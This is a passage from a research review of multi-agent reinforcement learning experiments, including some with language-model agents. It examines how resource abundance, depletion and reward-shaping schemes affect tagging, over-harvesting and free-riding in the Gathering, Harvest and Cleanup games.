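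Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, found a related pattern with a different harm, the overloading of a shared resource. Language-model agents repeatedly decided whether to try to use the resource without knowing its capacity or how many other agents there were. When the resource was scarce, reinforcement learning made dangerous overloads more common. Johnson concludes that whether more sophisticated agents do better or worse depends on the ratio of capacity to population. Because the agents couldn't attack each other, the study extends the point about capability and scarcity to congestion but provides little evidence about aggression.

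Greater capability made agents less selfish in Wolfpack, the second game in the 2017 paper. Two agents play wolves that chase a prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance receives a reward, and each receives more if both are there. Hunting alone is the selfish policy, and it is easy because a wolf can ignore its partner. Cooperating is harder because the wolves must find each other before the hunt, or one must find the prey and wait for the other. Agents with larger networks hunted alone less often. Network size therefore had opposite effects in the two games, in each case favouring the behaviour that was harder to learn. Patience increased selfish behaviour in both games.

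Agents fired less when they learned from a larger store of recent experience. Leibo and colleagues compared stores of 100,000 and 1 million steps, equivalent to about 100 and 1,000 full episodes. They attribute the difference to the larger store having more examples of how a rival behaved, which helped agents dodge more than it helped them aim. If rivals are harder to hit, shooting takes longer and earns less.

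That explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't rule out another. A larger store also contains older experience, from when the rival behaved differently, and an agent that learns from it may be worse at aiming at the rival as it moves now. Under either explanation, the agents became less aggressive because attacks were less effective, while the supply of apples stayed the same.

### A Prisoner's Dilemma made of trained policies

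Leibo and colleagues tested whether Gathering is formally a social dilemma by filling in its payoff table from matches between trained policies. The cooperators were policies trained with plentiful apples and short removals, and the defectors were policies trained with scarce apples and long removals. Each match lasted one episode, and they repeated the matches until the averages settled. They made a separate table for each combination of respawn time and removal time.

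Some of these tables did not meet the conditions for a social dilemma, and most of those that did were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Greed here is the temptation to remove a peaceful rival and take all the apples, and fear is the risk of being the only one who doesn't shoot. Two aggressive agents tend to tag each other in turn, so each gets some time alone with the apples. A peaceful agent that faces an aggressive one never gets that time, so mutual defection yields more reward than being exploited.

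Abundance affects these two motives differently. If each agent can already eat as fast as it can walk, greed disappears because removing a peaceful rival gains nothing. But an agent removed by an aggressive rival still loses everything it would have eaten, which is more in a rich orchard. In the threshold model, where each agent can eat at most 0.5 apples per step, an agent removed for 25 steps loses 6.25 apples when the supply is 0.5 and 12.5 when the supply is 1 or more. Shooting an aggressive rival first could prevent that loss.

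Abundant apples therefore remove the reason to start a fight, but agents may still have a reason to fight back. The agents in the richest settings learned alongside partners that also had nothing to gain from attacking, so their peaceful behaviour is not evidence of how they would respond to a partner that had learned to shoot in a different setting.

The payoff tables may not isolate the effect of shooting, because agents that trained with scarce apples probably differ from the others in more than their use of the beam. They may also take different routes or wait in different places, and these habits would affect the payoffs too. The partner-swapping results suggest that the tables may also understate how much an attack can earn. If shooting skill depends on a familiar rival, aggressive policies may land fewer hits on the unfamiliar partners in these matches than they did in training. A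 cleaner test would compare a trained policy with a copy whose beam is disabled, so that the two differed only in their ability to shoot.

### How far the result extends

Gathering is a good test of aggression because the agents can't destroy the apple supply and have no upkeep to neglect. For the same reasons, it can't be used to test whether abundance reduces over-harvesting or free-riding. Abundance can change during training in games where regrowth depends on the remaining stock. In Perolat and colleagues' Harvest experiment, conflict began in scarce conditions and later spread to richer ones.

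The number of agents also matters, because in a larger group bystanders share the gain from each attack, but more rivals might shoot. The 2017 experiment had only two agents, so it cannot show which effect would be stronger.

All the agents were also independent learners, which means they didn't reason about how a rival would respond to an attack and learned about retaliation only by experiencing it. Leibo and colleagues describe this learning as a model of habit and limit their conclusions to the part of cooperation that comes from habit rather than deliberation. An agent that could predict a cycle of revenge might hold back at levels of apple supply where these agents attacked, but it might also see an advantage in shooting first.

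### Later versions of the game

Researchers have reused Gathering many times, but no re-run from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied the apple supply. An earlier study, *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018), tested a new method for producing cooperation and fixed the respawn time at 40 steps and the removal time at 20. The central result on abundance therefore still rests mainly on the original experiment.

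The most relevant recent version uses programs instead of neural networks. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) asked two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to write a program to play Gathering. Ten agents ran the same program, and the language model then received the results and revised it, three times in all. Apples always returned after 25 steps, and two hits removed an agent for 25 steps.

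In one condition, the language model received only the average reward per agent. In another, it also received scores for the group's efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace, where peace is the average number of agents in play. Among the programs Gallego inspected, those written with the extra scores divided the map into territories, so that each agent collected the apples nearest to it and attacked nobody. Those written with the reward alone had elaborate combat routines that wasted actions.

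The apple supply was the same in both conditions, so it cannot explain the large difference in aggression. The total harvest hardly differed either. For Gemini it was 4.58 apples per step with the reward alone and 4.59 with the extra scores, and for Claude it was 3.47 and 3.53.

However, Gallego's version removes the temptation that makes Gathering a dilemma. All ten agents run the same program, and the language model tries to raise their average reward, which doesn't increase when one agent takes an apple from another. The experiment shows that a language model can find a peaceful way to share apples, but not that selfish agents would keep to it.

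*Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients* (Khan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), an older study, comes closer to testing scarcity in a large group. It adapted *MAgent* (2017), a platform for simulations with many agents. The platform includes its own gathering game, in which trained agents rush for the food and try to kill each other when they come close. The 2018 study placed either 230 or 630 agents in a world with 160 items of food, so the smaller group had about 0.7 items per agent and the larger group about 0.25.

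Over 100 games, an average of 227 agents survived in the group of 230 and 490 in the group of 630, so the death rate rose from about 1 per cent to 22 per cent. In the larger group, agents near the food hurried to eat it, while those further away began killing others. This agrees with the Gathering result, although the agents used a different learning algorithm.

Adding agents reduces the food for each one, but it also puts more potential victims within reach, and either could increase the killing. Separating scarcity from crowding would require keeping the number of agents fixed and changing only the food. The incentives also differ from those in Gathering. All the agents shared one policy, which the algorithm trained to increase their combined reward. Attacks carried a small penalty, although one passage of the paper also mentions a reward for killing.

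Bejjani and colleagues changed the food supply directly, but with attacks switched off. Their agents need biomass to reproduce. When the share of squares that started with biomass increased from one in sixteen to one in two, the average peak population rose from 1,608 to 5,353. Eight times as many starting sites supported about 3.3 times as many agents at the peak, so population growth used part of the extra supply. Gathering always has two agents, so this effect can't occur there.

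Papers also use the name "Gathering" for games with different rules. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) uses it for a game with Harvest's regrowth rule, under which agents can destroy their own supply.

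## Harvest: peace, depletion, then conflict

Agents in Harvest can destroy their own food supply, unlike those in Gathering. In the original version, which Perolat and colleagues called the commons game, twelve agents share an orchard where apples regrow only near other apples. Early in training, apples were plentiful and the agents were peaceful. Later they stripped the orchard, and after that they began to shoot each other out of the game.

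### How the orchard regrows

Picking an apple earns a reward of 1, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. Whether the apple grows back depends on how many others remain within two squares of where it stood:

| Apples within two squares | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no regrowth |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 10 steps |

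The average wait is 1 divided by the chance per step, and it holds only while the number of nearby apples stays the same.

A small example, not taken from the paper, shows why restraint can benefit a group but not each member. Suppose a patch consists of five squares in a cross, so each lies within two squares of all the others.

| Apples left on the patch | Empty squares | Chance for each | New apples per step |
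|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The patch produces the most apples when three are left on it. A lone agent that leaves those three and eats only what regrows collects about one apple every ten steps. At a discount factor of 0.99, those future apples are worth about 10 apples now, while stripping the patch yields 3 apples and nothing afterwards. But if four agents share the regrowth equally, each share is worth only about 2.5 apples, so an agent that can grab all three apples does better by stripping the patch. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* similarly explains that its larger groups collapse because the harvester keeps the whole apple but bears only part of the future loss.

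An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably, and its income rose steadily with training. Perolat and colleagues designed the larger, open map so that one agent could not remove all the apples but several harvesting at once easily could. Apples on that map are therefore abundant for a single agent but become scarce when twelve agents harvest them.

The beam and the learning method are much the same as in Gathering, except that in Harvest a single hit removes the victim for 25 steps.

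### Four measures of a group

Perolat and colleagues scored each episode in four ways, because an individual agent's income says little about how the group is doing.

- Efficiency is the number of apples the whole group collects per step.
- Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It equals 1 if all agents collect the same amount and about 0.08 if one of the twelve collects everything.
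- Sustainability is the average step at which agents collect their apples. A harvest spread evenly over 1,000 steps scores about 500, while agents that finish off the orchard by step 200 score less than 200.
- Peace is the average number of agents in play, which is 12 if nobody hits anybody.

Each hit removes an agent for 25 steps, which lowers peace by 0.025 in a 1,000-step episode, so forty hits lower it by 1. Unlike the count of shots in Gathering, peace is unaffected by misses, but it doesn't show how many apples were nearby when an agent fired.

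### Three phases of training

The first phase, which Perolat and colleagues call naivety, lasted until about episode 900. At first the agents wandered at random and ate whatever they came across. They left so many apples uneaten that the group's harvest was already close to the highest it would reach. As they learned, they moved towards denser patches and hit each other less, and peace rose.

Perolat and colleagues attribute the rise in peace to agents finding no benefit in tagging. Some of the rise would have happened anyway, because agents fire fewer random shots as training proceeds. If all twelve agents stayed in play, random actions alone would produce about 1,500 shots per episode at the start of training, but only about 150 once the rate of random actions reaches its minimum.

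Sustainability was already falling during this phase because the agents were collecting their apples earlier and earlier, although the orchard remained healthy throughout each episode. Around episode 900, they began collecting apples too quickly for the orchard to recover, and the second phase, tragedy, began. At the height of the tragedy phase, the orchard was bare about halfway through an episode. At the lowest point, the trained agents collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting at random.

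The harvest began to recover around episode 1,500, at the start of the phase that Perolat and colleagues call maturity. Agents discovered that when apples were very scarce, they could tag a rival and take apples it would have eaten. They then learned to tag when apples were increasingly abundant. Peace fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability rose to slightly above their original levels.

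### Did plenty only postpone the fighting?

This sequence is the strongest evidence that abundance can postpone aggression instead of preventing it. Every episode started with the same full orchard and used the same regrowth rule, yet agents that had first learned not to tag later learned to tag. A group that is peaceful when resources are abundant may therefore not yet have learned how to exhaust its supply, or how to profit from removing rivals.

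In Gathering, too, Leibo and colleagues found that when training changed how often agents used the beam, the change was almost always an increase, but the supply in that game did not shrink as the agents improved. In Harvest, skill also leads to conflict in a second way, because agents that harvest better create the scarcity that first makes tagging worthwhile.

Perolat and colleagues did not compare tagging under different starting stocks or regrowth rates, so their experiment does not show whether a richer orchard would have gone through the same phases. The number of apples varied during training only because the agents' behaviour changed it, so abundance both affected their behaviour and resulted from it.

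In a rich enough orchard, the agents might have avoided the tragedy, just as a large enough fish stock survives full effort in the fishery of Danassis and colleagues. The 2017 orchard was not that rich, because twelve agents emptied it. The case for postponement therefore applies to supplies that skilled agents can exhaust, not to the richest settings in Gathering.

The spread of tagging from scarce to richer conditions is also ambiguous, because tagging removes harvesters and so leaves more apples on the trees. Later shots would take place among more apples even if the agents were no more willing to shoot than before. Peace averaged over a whole episode cannot distinguish this effect from a greater willingness to shoot. Each episode starts with a full orchard, so counting hits in the first 50 steps at successive stages of training would be a more direct test.

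Scarcity may have mattered mainly because it made the benefit of tagging easy to learn. An agent that removes a rival from a nearly bare orchard can eat the disputed apple within a few steps, whereas in a full orchard the benefit comes later and is harder to link to the tag. If so, agents could keep tagging after a temporary shortage ends, while agents that never experienced a shortage might never learn to tag. Testing this would require an orchard that stays full however well the agents harvest.

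### Why the harvest recovered as peace fell

If agents are tagged 160 times per episode, an average of four of the twelve are out of play, and the orchard has to support only eight harvesters. Perolat and colleagues conclude that tagging reduced the active population to a level the orchard could support.

They also trained the agents without the beam. Final sustainability was considerably lower, and the agents frequently emptied the orchard before the episode ended. Preventing aggression made over-harvesting worse, and a designer who measured only peace would have seen a perfect score and missed the depletion.

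The two runs differed in whether agents could tag, so they are good evidence that tagging protected the stock, but weaker evidence about how. Time-outs reduce the number of harvesters, but the risk of a hit may also teach agents to keep away from contested patches. An experimenter could separate these effects by disabling the beam and removing agents at random for 25 steps at a time, as often as agents had tagged each other.

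In the simple threshold model, an attacker in a group of twelve gained only if a removal lasted more than 55 steps. Removals here lasted 25 steps, so the model does not explain why agents tagged at all.

Harvest departs from that model in three ways that favour the attacker. One hit is enough, so an attack may take fewer than five steps. Agents compete for particular patches, so an attacker may gain most of what a nearby rival would have eaten, rather than an eleventh of it. The apples that the rival leaves behind also help new apples grow.

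### Tagging as the better choice for each agent

Perolat and colleagues next asked whether an agent would earn more by tagging or by not tagging, given what the others do. They used a Schelling diagram, which plots the average income from each of two choices against the number of other players making one of them. Here the choices were a policy that tags and one that does not.

The diagram compares what one agent earns with each policy when the behaviour of the other eleven is held fixed. After 3,000 episodes of training, the tagging policy earned more regardless of how many of the others were non-taggers, so the only stable outcome is for all twelve to tag.

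The average income of the whole group, shown by a third line in the diagram, peaks with seven non-taggers and five taggers. The group would earn more if seven of its members stopped tagging, but each of those seven would earn less than it could by tagging.

Some tagging raises the group's income, presumably by protecting the orchard, while too much takes agents away from the harvest. The group's income therefore does not peak at twelve non-taggers either, and not every shot is a failure to cooperate.

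The diagram from early in training, after 500 episodes, shows that if one agent switched from tagging to not tagging, the incomes of all the others fell, whether they were taggers or not. Active rivals therefore reduced each other's incomes even while apples were plentiful, so the agents had a conflict of interest during the peaceful phase too.

By episode 3,000, such a switch had come to affect taggers and non-taggers differently. When a group had more than five non-taggers, an additional one lowered the income of the other non-taggers but raised that of the remaining taggers, who now had one more rival that would not tag them back.

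Other researchers have drawn Schelling diagrams for Harvest with different definitions of cooperation. Hughes and colleagues created cooperators by preventing some agents from picking apples in sparse areas, so their diagram measures the value of restraint in harvesting rather than the value of not firing at other agents. Guo and colleagues used agents trained on the group's total reward as cooperators and agents trained on their individual rewards as defectors.

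On an open map, Guo and colleagues found fear without greed. An agent does better to hold back if everyone else does, but a single defector can ruin the harvest for the rest by eating the last apple in one patch after another. The abundance then sustains itself as long as every agent expects the others to hold back. In the tagging diagram, by contrast, an agent has a reason to tag even when all the others are peaceful.

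### Private territory and inequality

An agent that could keep rivals out of part of the orchard would have the same reason to conserve apples there as an agent living alone. Perolat and colleagues tested this by giving the beam to only one of the twelve agents. That agent stayed in a smaller part of the map than the others, used the beam to drive them away and collected more apples than they did. It generally kept its territory productive, while the other eleven depleted most of the remaining map.

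All twelve agents had the same incentive to eat and started with the same orchard, but only the successful one could exclude the others. This supports the economic argument that an owner conserves a resource because it alone will benefit from future harvests. It also shows a drawback, since the excluded agents had to compete for the rest of the orchard.

Perolat and colleagues then gave the beam back to every agent and built maps divided into regions. Three maps had apples in the same places. The first had walls with one entrance to each region, the second had walls with three entrances to each, and the third had no walls. A fourth map kept the single entrances but packed the apples in one corner more closely, so they regrew faster there.

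Inequality was greater where agents could more easily keep others out. On maps with single entrances, the first agent to learn to do this could take most of the apples for a long time. On maps with several entrances or no walls, learning it first gave an agent no such advantage. Three of the maps had the same apples, so the differences among them must come from the walls, not the supply. A single entrance makes a territory easier to defend, and ease of defence is also a condition for territorial behaviour in Jerram Brown's account of birds.

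The other agents eventually caught up with the first learner's income on the ordinary single-entrance map, but never did on the map with the rich corner. This is the closest the paper comes to varying the supply, and it suggests that local abundance can help one agent keep a monopoly, perhaps because the richest area is most worth holding. Because the comparison covers income and not tagging, it does not establish whether agents fought more over the rich corner than over the others.

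### What later experiments confirm

Later studies have supported the depletion finding. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) reports that selfish agents in the five-agent version of Harvest did well early in training, then exhausted the apples sooner as they became more efficient. In Guo and colleagues' study, selfish agents left an average of 0.9 apples on the open map, while agents trained on a shared reward left about 24.

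The recovery is much less certain. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (Caftory, Zemach et al., 2026) reproduces both the collapse and the later improvement with deep Q-networks, but presents only one run. Agents trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a learning method that has since become more common in this field, depleted the orchard and never recovered, even with prolonged training and across a range of settings.

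Caftory and colleagues suggest that the learning method may be responsible. PPO learns from an agent's latest experience, so once every agent is greedy, it has only greedy play to learn from. A deep Q-network also learns from stored experience, which may include episodes from before the collapse.

Stored experience does not seem to be enough, though. *Gossip Agents* used ordinary deep Q-network agents as a baseline for a reputation scheme, and averaged over ten runs, they did not recover. Their income peaked at about 67 apples per agent and fell to about 50, while the average step at which they collected apples fell from about 480 to 260. Training ran beyond 5,000 episodes, well past the point where the 2017 agents had recovered.

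That experiment used ten agents instead of twelve, and each saw only five squares in any direction. Agents with a shorter view may find it harder to hit rivals or hold a territory, so the different outcome does not refute the 2017 result. But it does mean that designers cannot count on conflict to save an orchard. The more dependable finding for them is that skilled, self-interested agents exhaust this kind of supply.

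The type of beam may also matter. In Hughes and colleagues' version, a hit imposes a fine but doesn't remove the victim, so all five agents can keep harvesting. Their selfish agents failed to sustain the orchard. This fits the explanation that removals preserved the orchard in the 2017 study, although the group size and learning algorithm also differed.

Late fighting does not always bring a benefit. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) extended training to 14 million frames, twice the usual length, for agents with memory whose rewards reflected social preferences as well as apples. Under most of the new method's settings, results barely changed in the second half of training, but under one the agents collapsed into beam fights. This supports the warning that a quiet period may not last, but late conflict is not inevitable, since most of the agents trained for just as long without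 such a collapse.

Other experiments suggest that agents can learn restraint without first destroying the supply, even when apples are scarce. In *Understanding the World to Solve Social Dilemmas using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ríos, Quijano and Giraldo (2023) placed two agents on a single patch with fewer apples per agent and slower regrowth than in earlier work. Agents trained with PPO, or with a method that learns from stored experience, repeatedly depleted the patch. Agents that learned to predict how the world would change avoided this by waiting for more apples to grow when only one remained.

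The agents showed restraint in harvesting apples but not towards each other. Ríos and colleagues extracted predictions from the agents' models and found attacks on the rival among them, which they interpret as a sign that the agents saw the rival as a threat. The experiment shows that foresight can solve over-harvesting without removing a motive for aggression. Whether scarcity caused the hostility is unclear, because there was no version with more abundant resources for comparison.

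Abundance can also lead some agents to harvest with more restraint. *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023) describes foragers that evolved in a large shared world and were then tested separately with many or few resources. Nine of 50 were greedier when resources were scarce. When resources were plentiful, these nine stayed close to them without eating too much, which allowed the supply to spread. The other 41 showed no significant difference.

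Knowing how the orchard works does not guarantee restraint either. In the Harvest variant of *OpenSocialJax*, published in October 2026, teams of five language-model agents played five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map. Apples of different colours ripened and rotted under hidden rules. The models were not retrained between trials, but each agent carried forward notes on what it had learned. All eight models tested emptied the orchard in every trial.

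Teams running Claude Opus 5.5 kept their orchard productive for much longer than the other teams did, because the agents correctly inferred that they should wait for apples to regrow. Their orchard lasted longest in the second trial and began to fail sooner in later trials. From the third trial on, almost all the agents concluded that restraint was not worthwhile because others would take the apples anyway. One wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do."

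The 2017 agents emptied the orchard because they had become good at harvesting. The language-model agents had understood the value of waiting, but they stopped waiting after seeing how the others behaved. When Claude Opus 5.5 controlled only one agent in a team with four other models, its advantage disappeared, and the orchard ran out as quickly as it did for teams made up only of one of the weaker models. The Claude agent still picked apples at their most valuable stage, but it no longer left any to regrow.

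## Cleanup and the effect of changing incentives instead of supply

In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clean a river. The group therefore has to produce its own abundance, whereas apples in Gathering regrow whatever the agents do, and Harvest starts every episode with a full orchard. Selfish agents fail at this because they leave the cleaning to each other, which can happen without any agent attacking another.

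### How the river controls the apples

In the version of Cleanup that Hughes and colleagues introduced in 2018, five agents share a map with an orchard and a separate river. Agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they eat and nothing for cleaning the river. As waste builds up in the river, apples grow more slowly, and beyond a certain level they stop growing. Each episode begins with waste just above that level, so the agents have no apples to eat until at least one of them cleans.

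The exact rule appears in a later study of people and learning agents by Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*:

chance of regrowth = base rate × (threshold − polluted share) ÷ (threshold − clean level)

The polluted share is the fraction of the river that waste covers. Apples grow at the full base rate when the polluted share is at or below the clean level, and they stop growing when it reaches the threshold. For learning agents, the base rate was 0.03 per step, the threshold 32 per cent and the clean level zero. The last column below shows what doubling the base rate would do.

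| Share of river polluted | Chance of regrowth, base rate 0.03 | Chance of regrowth, base rate 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 8% | 0.0225 | 0.045 |
| 16% | 0.015 | 0.03 |
| 24% | 0.0075 | 0.015 |
| 32% or more | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the base rate doubles regrowth at every pollution level below the threshold but makes no difference above it, so if nobody cleans, an orchard with the doubled rate ends up as bare as one without it.

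### Why selfish agents free-ride

The 2025 study measured the temptation directly. Its 120 participants played Cleanup in groups of five, in episodes of 2,000 steps that each lasted about two minutes. The researchers counted anyone who spent at least 76 steps cleaning as a cooperator and everyone else as a defector.

| Player's situation | Average apples eaten |
|---|---|
| Defects while the other four cooperate | 466 |
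| Cooperates along with everyone else | 372 |
| Cooperates while the other four defect | 150 |
| Defects along with everyone else | 110 |

These payoffs contain greed but no fear, as in Chicken. A player does best by leaving the river to others, but if nobody else will clean it, doing so alone still gives a higher reward than letting the orchard die. The 2018 experiments with learning agents also found greed in Cleanup. Defectors in all-defector groups still got some food, partly because people started each episode with a clean river and a full orchard and could eat before pollution built up.

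Attacking in Cleanup offers much less. As in the same paper's Harvest, the beam only imposes a fine, taking 1 point from the user and 50 from the target. The attacker gets no extra apples unless the fine changes how others behave. The beam is harsher in the version of Cleanup in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a suite of test games for groups of agents, where a hit removes one of the seven players for 50 steps. The attacker then has fewer rivals in the orchard for a while, but it may have removed the player who was about to clean the river.

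A fall in attacks is therefore poor evidence of cooperation in this game. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) counted both attacks and cleaning actions while agents learned a version of Cleanup in which a hit moves the victim to a random starting point. Attacks fell during training and settled at between 50 and 100 shots per run of the game, but cleaning also fell, to about 200 actions. Counting only shots would have missed the decline in cleaning, though some of that decline may reflect better aim at the waste.

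Language-model agents also drift towards free-riding, and success seems to encourage it. In the Cleanup variant of *OpenSocialJax*, agents have to discover which combinations of tools remove which kinds of waste. After a trial in which the apples grew well, some agents decided to rely on others to clean. They saw only their own apple rewards, so they could easily credit a good harvest to their own harvesting. Teams running GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less in later trials and earned less. Teams running Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept up both their cleaning and their income, so when fewer of their agents cleaned, they may have been dividing the labour rather than free-riding.

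When five different models shared one river, Claude Opus 5.5 did a growing share of the cleaning, while the DeepSeek and Qwen agents almost stopped cleaning. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except the all-Claude team. Claude's agent earned far less than it did among copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained the most. One willing agent could keep the apple supply going, though it earned less by doing so. In the Harvest variant, one agent's restraint was not enough to sustain the supply.

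### What faster growth could and could not do

A simple example, not taken from any study, shows why abundance affects free-riding differently from attacks. Suppose one of five agents spends half its time cleaning, which is enough to keep the apples growing. The agents divide the harvest in proportion to the time they spend in the orchard, where each can eat at most 0.5 apples per step.

| Apples grown per step | Part-time cleaner's income | Each free-rider's income | Advantage of free-riding |
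|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2.25 or more | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Both the cleaner and the free-riders earn more as apple growth increases, but the free-riders always earn twice as much as the cleaner. In Gathering, agents gain nothing by removing a rival once there are more apples than they can eat. In Cleanup, that same abundance makes free-riding most rewarding, because an agent that leaves a full orchard to clean the river gives up the most apples.

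Faster apple growth would not reduce the routine cleaning either. Below the threshold, new waste appears on half of all steps, however polluted the river is, so the group must remove one unit every two steps on average to hold the river at any steady level. A group with faster-growing apples can tolerate a dirtier river, which saves some cleaning at the start but none of the upkeep. Slowing the pollution would reduce the upkeep, so a designer who wants less free-riding might do better to make the supply easier to maintain than to make it larger.

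Faster apple growth could still help agents learn to clean. An agent that cleans some waste by chance early in training would find apples sooner, making the link between cleaning and eating easier to learn. A lone cleaner also earns more when apples grow faster, so a selfish agent has a stronger reason to clean when nobody else does. Both effects make it more likely that someone cleans, but they don't give the others a reason to help.

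No study appears to have varied apple growth or pollution in Cleanup and measured how much agents cleaned or fined each other. The claim that abundance reduces aggression is therefore untested in this game, as is the weaker claim that it reduces free-riding. The 2025 study used different growth rules for people and learning agents, with base rates of 0.067 and 0.03 respectively. But the players, pollution settings and episode lengths also differed, so comparing the two groups would not show the effect of supply.

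A proper test would hold the pollution rate fixed and try at least three base rates. It would record how much waste the agents removed, how evenly they shared the work, and how often they used the beam. A second set of runs would vary the pollution rate instead.

### Disliking being ahead and disliking being behind

Researchers have put more effort into changing agents' incentives than into changing supply. The remedies below did not change the resource growth rules, so they show how much behaviour can change when supply stays the same, but not how well each remedy would work if resources were more or less abundant.

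An early and influential example is the 2018 paper by Hughes and colleagues, which adapted a model of fairness from behavioural economics. Each agent's reward becomes

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where rᵢ is the agent's own reward, the sums run over the other agents, and N is the size of the group. The α term is a penalty for being behind others, which the paper loosely compares to envy. The β term is a penalty for being ahead, which it compares to guilt. Because agents eat at different moments, the game version compares running totals in which older rewards gradually fade.

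Suppose four agents have running totals of 8 and the fifth, which has been cleaning, has 0. At the values that gave the strongest results, α = 5 and β = 0.05, the cleaner's penalty for being behind is 40 and each eater's penalty for being ahead is 0.1. The eaters' penalty still matters because it recurs at every step while the gap lasts, and in ten steps it would cancel out the reward from one apple.

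The two penalties solved different problems. Selfish agents failed in Cleanup, but when all five agents in a group disliked being ahead, two of them regularly cleaned large amounts of waste and the group's income rose sharply. An agent that is ahead can close the gap by cleaning, since that gives the others more to eat. Disliking being behind did not help, because a fine may discourage free-riding but does not make cleaning more attractive.

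In Harvest the pattern reversed. Disliking being behind improved results much more than disliking being ahead, which helped only a little. The improvement occurred even when only one of the five agents disliked being behind, because that agent fined the others when they over-harvested. When the researchers delayed the penalties, the benefits disappeared in both games. The penalties seem to work as an early warning, by making selfish behaviour less rewarding long before the apples run out.

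This remedy reduced free-riding in Cleanup without relying on punishment, but in Harvest it reduced over-harvesting through aggression. The fines greatly lowered the group's reward, so the agents ate more apples than their final scores reflect.

Dislike of being behind can also produce spite. In a small side experiment, two agents were in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other, and the poorer agent had a button that destroyed whatever its neighbour had not yet eaten. Pressing the button gained it no apples, so selfish agents had no reason to do so, but agents that disliked being behind pressed it anyway. Some of the Namibian herders similarly paid to destroy a stranger's money.

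Abundance could even make matters worse for such agents. If everyone's harvest doubles, the gaps between them double too, while issuing a fine still takes only 1 point from the agent that issues it. An agent that cares about its relative position then has more reason to fine others and loses a smaller share of its harvest by doing so. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it is a reason to doubt that a supply level that calms selfish agents would also calm agents with social preferences.

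### Incentives that adjust to changing rewards

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* presents a method called DRIVE, in which agents adjust each other's rewards. When a step goes at least as well as an agent expected, the agent reports its reward to its neighbours, which in Harvest are the agents it can see. Each neighbour replies with its own recent average reward minus the reported reward, which is negative if the neighbour has been doing worse. The reporting agent adds the lowest reply it receives to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts the lowest reply it gave from its own reward.

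With two agents, this swaps the rewards of an exploiter and its victim. The table gives the paper's measured payoffs per step in two-agent Harvest, and its last column shows those payoffs with the swap applied.

| Agent's situation | Reward from the game | Reward after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Defects against a cooperator | 0.9 | −0.01 |
| Cooperates with a defector | −0.01 | 0.9 |
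| Both defect | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Before the exchange, defecting pays more whatever the other agent does. Afterwards, cooperating does.

The measured payoffs rank as in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but they fail the further condition that steady cooperation should earn more than taking turns at exploitation. An exploiter and its victim together earn about 0.89 per step, while two cooperators together earn 0.6. Two agents that took turns stunning each other would therefore average about 0.45 each, roughly 50% more than the 0.3 each that two peaceful agents earn. This fits the finding of Perolat and colleagues that some tagging raises a group's income in Harvest, and it means that an incentive for peace could reduce the total harvest.

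The researchers then changed the size of the rewards during training. In one schedule every reward grew steadily to about five times its original size, and in another it shrank to about 2 per cent. DRIVE's performance barely changed under these schedules or under a stepwise increase. Under a fluctuating schedule it dipped when rewards came close to zero, then recovered. In twelve-agent Harvest, a rival method called MATE, in which agents reward each other with fixed-size tokens, did slightly better than DRIVE when rewards stayed constant, but its performance held up only under the steady increase when rewards changed.

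The experiment made each apple worth five times as much without changing how the orchard regrew or how quickly a single agent could strip a patch, so it tested a change in the value of apples rather than their supply. The change made no difference to agents without an incentive scheme, because the learning algorithm standardised their returns before using them. Losses grew in proportion to rewards, so the balance between them stayed the same, unlike in the Hawk–Dove example, where only the prize grew.

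DRIVE reduced over-harvesting, judging by how late in the episode agents were still collecting apples. MATE was worse at protecting the apples but usually better at limiting aggression, since its agents spent less time tagged out of the game than DRIVE's under every changing schedule except the stepwise increase. The experiments did not include Cleanup, so they offer no evidence about free-riding on upkeep.

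The method also depends on honest reports. An exploiter that never reports its reward receives no replies and keeps its full gain, and a neighbour that sends false replies can penalise an agent that did nothing wrong.

### Reputation in Cleanup and gossip in Harvest

Making contributions visible can lead agents to clean more. In the 2025 study, Hughes and colleagues penalized learning agents heavily for having recently cleaned less than the group average and lightly for having cleaned more. In one condition, the agents could see how much each of the others had cleaned, and in the other, noise obscured this. People played under similar conditions, either with distinct colours and a display of everyone's contributions or without them, but had no artificial penalty.

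| Players | Condition | Cleaning steps per group | Points per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning agents | Anonymous | 299 | 339 |
| Learning agents | Identifiable | 422 | 604 |
| People | Anonymous | 337 | 982 |
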